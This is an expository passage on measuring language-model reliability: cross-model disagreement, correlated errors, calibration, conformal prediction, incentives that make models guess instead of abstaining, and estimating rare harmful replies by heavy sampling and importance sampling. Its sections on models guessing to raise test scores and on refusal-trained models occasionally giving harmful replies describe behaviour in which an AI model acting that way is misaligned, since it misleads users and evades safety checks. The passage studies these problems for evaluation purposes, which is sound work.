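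The lower figure does not by itself show that rewording confuses these models. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, it would get four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time, and sixteen 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one model had got wrong at least once in four tries, which favours questions with unstable answers. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the related questions may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording.

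On the exam, the five best models succeeded at least once in every family when given several tries, so they rarely lacked the ability. Their remaining mistakes depended on the draw or the version of the question, and a user who asked several times in several ways would have a fair chance of noticing them. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

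Rewording a harder factual question can reveal only so much, because the same network answers every version. If the training text repeated a false birth year, the model may give that year however the user asks. A separately developed model might give a different year, though it may have learned from the same text.

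## Disagreement between different language models

Comparing two language models can expose confident errors that repeated sampling of one model misses. If one model always gives 1871 as the engineer's birth year and another always gives 1874, at least one is wrong. The comparison misses the error when both models give the same wrong year, and separately developed models share mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

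### Similarity between models and within one model

Hamidieh and colleagues compare a model's answers with each other and with the answers of a panel of models:

Disagreement = S_within − S_between

S_within is the average similarity between two answers from the model under test. S_between is the average similarity between one of its answers and an answer from the panel. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

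The researchers treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the model's own variation, 1 − S_within, as aleatoric. S_within cancels when they add the two:

Total = (1 − S_within) + (S_within − S_between) = 1 − S_between

Suppose the tested model and one other model in a panel of five always answer 1871, while the other three always give other years. If two answers score 1 when the years match and 0 when they don't, S_within is 1 and S_between is 2/5. The tested model's own variation is zero, but the disagreement is 0.6. If every model chose evenly among the same eight names for a fictional sea captain, S_within and S_between would both be 1/8. The disagreement would correctly be zero, but the total would still be 7/8, which would be a false warning. Real similarity scores are less clear-cut, because two sentences that differ only in one digit of a year may get almost the same list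 of numbers.

The panel consisted of Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different company. The ten tasks included answering questions, arithmetic, translation and summarising, with 100 prompts for each. To keep the comparison fair, both methods used ten answers per prompt, either ten from the tested model or two from each of the five. These are the average AUROCs for six of the tasks:

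| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Conversation about a text (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| School arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

With all tasks and models pooled, the gain was smaller, from 0.707 to 0.746. On a separate set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

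The researchers also let the system decline the questions with the highest uncertainty. When it answered 80% of the HotpotQA questions, its accuracy was 69.2% with the panel and 66.2% without it. On TruthfulQA, the panel lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

The panel helped most where the tested model was most consistent. Among the third of answers with the least variation, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This gap also appeared in the most consistent 5% of answers, and it narrowed as variation increased. Some systems save money by consulting a second model only when the first gives varied answers, so they skip the cases where a second model is most informative.

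Disagreement is less useful when a task has many good answers, since two summaries of an article can differ and both be good. It can also mislead when the tested model is better than its panel. Llama was the most accurate of the five at arithmetic, and adding the panel reduced its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63, probably because weaker models often disagreed with its correct answers. Across the tasks, disagreement worked best where the models answered the same questions correctly, since their right answers then matched while their wrong answers usually differed. TruthfulQA may also be difficult because it tests popular misconceptions, which separately trained models could easily share.

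A cheaper method has the second model read an answer instead of writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, calculate the answer's perplexity, which is high if the second model gives its words low probabilities:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the second model assigns to the answer's T tokens. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the perplexity is 1.3. If the last one is instead 0.02, because the second model assigns a higher probability to a different year, the perplexity is 4.1.

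On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. In the most striking case, OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while using Qwen to score OLMo's answers raised it to 0.90. On trivia, the first model's own probabilities sometimes worked better. All the models in these tests had 8 billion weights or fewer.

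### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

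Pairs of models matched more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. An accurate model has few apparent errors, so these cases make up a larger share of them.

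Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar errors. A preliminary analysis suggested that harder questions explained little of this, and that switching architectures alone might not prevent it.

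High correlations also appear in forecasts of real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on each question is its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77 across pairs. The mean was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

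Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single oracle with noise. The correlations between their errors can't establish this alone, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve as yes. Each forecasts 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

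Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, measured how much a shared reference inflates such figures. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The correlation between their errors was 0.90–0.93, and fell to 0.74–0.78 once the researchers removed the effect of the shared human mark, so that mark explained only a small part of the correlation. All three models gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few. Spiro's three models also shared a bias, since each overestimated the chance of a yes.

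### The effective number of members

Error correlation limits how much a larger panel can help. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ² and the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of their average error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent models has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the panel:

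m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten models with r = 0.78, m is 10/8.02, or about 1.25. Averaging them reduces the typical random error by about 10%, compared with 68% for ten independent models. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

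Spiro's raw correlation is the right one to use for averaging forecasts, even though part of it comes from the shared outcome, because averaging can't remove that part of the error. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share, and the formula leaves that bias out.

Recent leading models fit the middle row of the table. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. The errors of ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of only 0.18 on the same pairs, so the ten counted as 3.75 independent judges, although they were right 63% of the time on average.

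### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

These correlations are compatible with the gains that Hamidieh and colleagues found. Take two judges that each choose wrongly 8% of the time, close to the rate for the three leading models:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| One right, one wrong | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
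| Chance that an agreed choice is wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |

When the judges disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the chance that a particular judge is wrong rises from 8% to 50%, which makes disagreement a useful warning. Agreement is only weak reassurance, because it lowers that chance to about 5%, whereas it would lower it to less than 1% if the judges' errors were independent. Correlation also means that fewer errors trigger a warning. With a correlation of 0.56, about 60% of one judge's mistakes go unnoticed because the other makes the same mistake, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

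*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) observed this imbalance in a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The panel's majority answer was wrong on 37% of the questions where any model dissented, and on 9% of those where all nine agreed. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. The 9% may slightly overstate the error rate, since people disagree about many of these sentences and the models may sometimes have chosen a reasonable minority reading.

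Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two models that are both wrong about a two-way choice always agree, but separate slips in a long calculation rarely produce the same wrong number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. They were counted as unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. Two of these were not genuine errors, and the other four came from shared conventions or assumptions. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. More models with the same habit would have repeated the mistake, just as more realisations of one geological concept repeat its assumptions.

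### Voting among models

The most common answer among several models can be less reliable than the best single model's answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

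The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average accuracy of 74.6%. Shared errors are probably not the only reason it was less accurate than Gemini, because it gave the two weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, as much weight as the strongest.

Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them. The figure is weak evidence for this because, with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

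Small panels also seldom beat their best member. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026), who did not write the leaderboard study, formed all 4,060 sets of three from 30 models. On a demanding multiple-choice test, the panel's vote beat its best member in 10% of the sets. Users may not know which member is best, so Kim also picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 19% of the sets.

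Combining models is more attractive when the best one varies. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the best model differed across the three universities and depended on the measure. Averaging the three models' marks did about as well as using the best model at each university, and it avoided the risk of choosing a bad one.

Voting did better in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026). On questions about what a statute implies, the best ensemble built from a single model, with three different prompts, was right 87.2% of the time. An ensemble of five members with different architectures reached 91.9%. The researchers had searched for the best combination, which inflates the score, but a plain vote of nine members also reached 91.9%. Of the ensemble's remaining errors, 81% were on questions where answers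 differed both between model families and between prompts, so a reviewer who checked those questions could have caught most of the errors.

### Choosing members that differ

Models from different developers can still make similar errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a judge with a combination of models gained 10 points when the models' errors were least alike and 3 points when they were most alike. That comparison covered only six combinations, but it suggests measuring the overlap in errors directly.

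To measure how correlated the models' errors are, a user needs questions with known answers, similar to those the panel will face. Accuracy matters too, because a bad model can easily have a low correlation with the others. A coin toss's errors are uncorrelated with any model's, but adding it to a panel contributes no information. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models roughly doubled, from 1.88 to 3.83. The vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

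*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) chooses models by how much information each adds to the others. The most accurate models would make the best panel if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be a better addition if it is often right where the others fail. Kim's results suggest the practical benefit is modest. After allowing for accuracy, sets of models with fewer shared errors gained more from voting, but the effect was small, and most diversity measures largely reflected the models' accuracy.

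Developers could try to make models' errors less alike by training the models on different data or with different methods. Kim and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach, since models with the same architecture or developer had more similar errors. But their study compared existing models, so it can't show that deliberately changing the data or method would make the errors more independent without making the models worse.

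Giving models different evidence may be more practical. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a document the models had not received or a court ruling issued after their training. Another model could have helped only if it had access to that document or ruling. Manrique and colleagues also expect grounding answers in authoritative sources to help more than consensus.

Their experiment didn't test this, because every model worked without internet access. Spiro's forecasters all received the same question and background description, and the fact-checking study also used fixed evidence. As with the hydrologists' tracer test, the benefit would come from evidence that can contradict a shared assumption. The sources would also have to be independent, since two models that search the web separately may both rely on the same false page.

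## Checking and correcting a language model's stated uncertainty

Semantic entropy and cross-model disagreement help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong, but someone who has to act on an answer also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. A model can state its confidence as a number or hedge with words such as "probably", and a program can convert an uncertainty score into a probability. Researchers can check and correct any of these using questions with known answers, much as Nesvold and Bratvold used the record of past fields to correct oil forecasts.

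Hedging is a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Of the unhedged answers, 40.2% were wrong. Some questions lacked a detail needed to answer them, and only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail.

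### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank its answers well and still state badly wrong probabilities. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 85% confidence in another 100, of which 40 are right. The answers with higher confidence are more reliable, but both stated confidences are too high.

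The expected calibration error measures this gap. An analyst sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its size:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The gaps are 15 and 45 percentage points, so the calibration error is 30 points.

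The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The CRPS, used earlier for oil forecasts, is the Brier score added up over every possible production threshold. These are the results for the same 200 answers with three different sets of stated probabilities:

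| Stated confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.71 | 30 points | 0.31 |
| 80% and 40% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 answers are right, but it doesn't help in choosing between answers. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score penalises it for that.

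Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with its measured accuracy. A developer asks the model questions with known answers and finds how often it is right at each level of stated confidence. If it is right 80% of the time when it states 95%, and 40% of the time when it states 85%, the developer replaces 95% with 80% and 85% with 40%. The developer then has to test the new figures on other questions, because a share estimated from 100 answers is typically off by four or five percentage points.

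Another common method, temperature scaling, applies the temperature formula to the model's probabilities, using the T that best fits the known answers. With two options, a T of 2 turns 95% into 81% and 85% into 70%, but no T moves a probability from above 50% to below it, so no single T could correct both groups in the example.

Models often need recalibration because of how developers train them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They explain that pretraining favours calibration because it tends to scale a model's probabilities up or down if doing so would improve its predictions of text. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and doesn't push models towards calibration in this way.

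Recalibration does not reveal which answers are wrong. In the example, 20 of the 100 higher-confidence answers are wrong, and they still look the same as the 80 correct ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability for one. It works with any model and any score, and it has a mathematical guarantee. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

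1. Choose a score that is higher for less plausible answers, such as one minus the probability the model gives to the answer.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each of the 99 questions.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n questions and a permitted miss rate α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

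If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For the engineer's birth year, with 45% on 1871, 35% on 1874 and 20% on 1869, the program would return 1871 and 1874.

Suppose the 99 calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is when all 100 are drawn at random from the same source. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set contains that answer if its score is among the 90 lowest, so the probability that it does is at least 90%, averaged over random draws of the calibration questions and the new question. For one particular group of 99 calibration questions, the true coverage is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%. With 999 questions, the variation falls to about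 one point.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets may be too large to use. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% on more than a tenth of the questions, the threshold has to be at least 0.99, and the sets will include every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1%. If such confident errors are rarer, they can fall within the 10% of sets that are allowed to miss the correct answer, without raising the threshold.

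An average can also hide a group with very poor coverage. Suppose 95% of the questions are routine and 5% concern rare diseases. If coverage is 93% for the routine questions and 33% for the rare diseases, the average is the guaranteed 90%. If the same system moves to a specialist clinic where half the questions concern rare diseases, coverage falls to 63%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions don't resemble the calibration set. Nesvold and Bratvold's multipliers failed in a similar way on later oil fields.

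Separate thresholds for each group would help, but each group needs its own calibration questions. A 90% target requires at least nine per group, whereas a random sample of 99 questions would include only about five on rare diseases. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 per group.

### Sets of answers and abstention

Open-ended answers are harder because nobody can list and score every possible answer. Manchingal and colleagues describe several ways to adapt conformal prediction to language models. One calibrates how many answers the program samples and which ones it rejects, so that the resulting set meets a coverage target. Some others work without the model's probabilities, and some make an answer less specific until it is likely enough to be true, for example by changing "in 1871" to "in the early 1870s".

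Manchingal and colleagues' own method, which compares adapters on a shared model, also returns sets of answers, but without a conformal guarantee. On multiple-choice questions, the sets had 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and contained the right one 89–98% of the time. The method did not return exactly one answer for 9–27% of questions. It also gave ranges for the share of its answers that should be right, and the actual share fell within the range for 24 of 30 groups of answers.

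A system could decline to answer whenever its conformal set contains more than one option. The answers it does give could then be right less than 90% of the time, even if the sets have 90% coverage. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct answer, and 600 of the 1,000 contain only one option. If all 100 sets that miss the correct answer are among those 600, only 500 of the 600 answers the user sees, or 83%, are right. Anyone who uses conformal sets to decide when a system should answer therefore has to measure accuracy on the answered questions separately.

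### Tests that reward guessing

A model also has to abstain when its answer would be a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

In this theory, some errors originate in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a finished system need not make such errors. A program could answer the questions covered by a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong.

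The other part is the scoring, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on those and about 70 if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rate "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

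They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, which is a slip.)

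OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models will keep learning to guess as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses, even if a few new tests are added. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the case against accuracy-based tests. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from test scores rather than other parts of training.

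### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports how often models guess when they don't know the answer: 4% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's newest models therefore guess more than half the time, over a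 year after its own researchers explained the incentive to guess.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got 99% right would have a rate of 100%. The rate can also rise without any extra errors. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines 20%, which is a rate of 50%. If its successor correctly answers some of the declined questions, so that it gets 66% right and declines 14%, the rate rises to 59%.

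It is more informative to calculate the share of all questions that each model gets right and wrong. The table derives these from the published accuracies, rates and net scores, then scores the models with penalties of 1 and 9 points for a wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −130 |
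| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 29 |

Fable has the highest accuracy. Carbon scores best with a penalty of 1, as in the firm's own net score, and Argon scores best with a penalty of 9. Users who can easily check an answer may prefer Fable, but Argon is the better choice for those who would act on a false answer without checking it, even though it leaves half the questions without a full answer. The comparison at a penalty of 9 is a little unfair to the Claude models, which might have declined more often if the instructions had stated that penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question for this reason.

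Guessing can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a guessing rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, less than a year before Argon's 4%. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Rankings have also begun to change. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the firm's main index now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%. Under an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. A developer can therefore raise a model's place in at least one prominent ranking by making it abstain, though nobody outside Google knows whether this motivated the company.

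### Can a model tell when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that better scoring can't solve the problem because a language model has no way to detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts.

Argon's results are strong evidence against the practical part of this claim. About 96% of its full answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have scored about 96% by answering all of them, but no model scored above 68%. Argon must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The reply is more persuasive about confident errors, where the model's probabilities may contain nothing that distinguishes a false belief from a true one.

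Others accept the argument about incentives but think it is incomplete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a reward model trained on their choices also favours confidence. Changing how public tests are scored would not remove that preference.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how test scoring can enter training directly. Some developers use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a model responds to one problem eight times, declining seven times and guessing correctly once. The average reward is 1/8, so the guess scores 7/8 above it and each refusal scores 1/8 below. Training then makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to decline. The paper adds that reforming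 the tests can change this only where a test is also used as training data, and that models would still need separate training for honesty.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

The simplest change is to reward the model for declining to answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining scores r, answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.4, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for declining on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Too large a reward risks teaching the model to decline every question.

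A second approach trains the model to state a probability with its answer. Damani and colleagues worked on this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). A suitable reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence q:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving a false answer and stating 0% confidence. Stated probabilities also let each user choose a confidence threshold for accepting answers, whereas a reward for declining to answer builds one threshold into the model.

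*I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining in the prompt, along with short instructions to be truthful and humble. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the model's existing ability to recognize when it is right limits how well the method can work.

### Scoring and rewards for field forecasts

Norwegian oil companies did not routinely score their teams' forecasts or reward them for admitting doubt. A team that submitted an honestly wide range risked making its project look less attractive, just as a model that declines to answer a question loses the chance to earn a point.

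A company could reward honest ranges with the interval score, which adds the width of a P10–P90 range to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. The invented field had a range of 6 to 11 million cubic metres and produced 5.2, so the range scores 5 + 10 × 0.8, or 13. The range corrected from past errors, 2.5 to 10.9, contains the outcome, so it scores its width, 8.4. If the field had produced 8, the original range would have scored better, with 5 against 8.4, so a team would gain nothing by making every range as wide as possible.

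A reservoir forecast might be scored too late to affect the team that made it. A language-model developer can score answers quickly and adjust the rewards before the next training run, but only for questions with known answers, and those questions may differ from the ones users ask.

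## Rare and severe failures

A test of a few thousand questions can show how often a model is wrong, but the most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in it. A model that normally refuses to write a scam email might comply once in 100,000 replies to the same request. It might refuse every ordinary version of the request but comply whenever the prompt contains an unusual phrase. Or it might pass every test and then cause damage in a situation that no tester had created. More samples can expose the rare reply, and more prompts can expose the unusual phrase, but neither helps with a situation the tests don't include.

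### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a geological scenario has a probability of 1% and a team draws 100 independent ensemble members, the chance that none of them contains the scenario is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The team would need 299 members for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the software couldn't generate the scenario, no number of members would be enough.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test result can prove. If a failure has a probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is

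(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials falls to 5% when Np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p after N trials without a failure is about 3/N. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. Conformal prediction has the same problem, since guaranteeing at most one miss in a million takes at least 999,999 calibration questions.

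A failure with a one-in-a-million probability on each query should happen once in a million queries on average, and the chance of at least one in that many queries is 63%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester samples 100 replies to each of 100 prompts and finds no failures. If every reply has the same small risk of failure, this counts as 10,000 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the extra replies add no information, so the test has only 100 trials and up to 3% of prompts could cause failures.

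### Harmful replies that need thousands of samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. They used no tricks to get around the refusals. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Another language model, trained to judge harm, scored the replies.

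| Model | Harmful reply at temperature zero | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing one reply per request would have made four of these models look almost perfectly safe and hidden the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen.

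Few developers can afford 10,000 replies to every prompt. Importance sampling needs fewer, because it draws the replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model produces k replies x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

Probability of harm ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that reply under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. A reply that the alteration made 2,000 times more likely gets a weight of 1/2,000.

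Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies, the altered model gives one 20% of the time, and the alteration makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 100 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate, with a typical error of about 9%. Five hundred samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies, and it would take about 1.25 million samples from that model to reach the same 9% error.

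The gains are smaller in practice than in theory because altering a model's internal activations boosts some harmful replies much more than others. Angell and colleagues searched for the alteration settings that gave the most stable estimates. Their results generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method can fail without warning if the altered model gives one kind of harmful reply too rarely. Suppose the original model gives two kinds, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000. In 500 samples, the second kind almost never appears, and the estimate is half the true value. In about one run in 200 it does appear, with a weight of 5, and the estimate is then about 100 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run will probably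 give a stable and misleading answer. One of the automatic searches of the IC Fault Model failed in a similar way. It found many good fits but missed whole regions of possible models.

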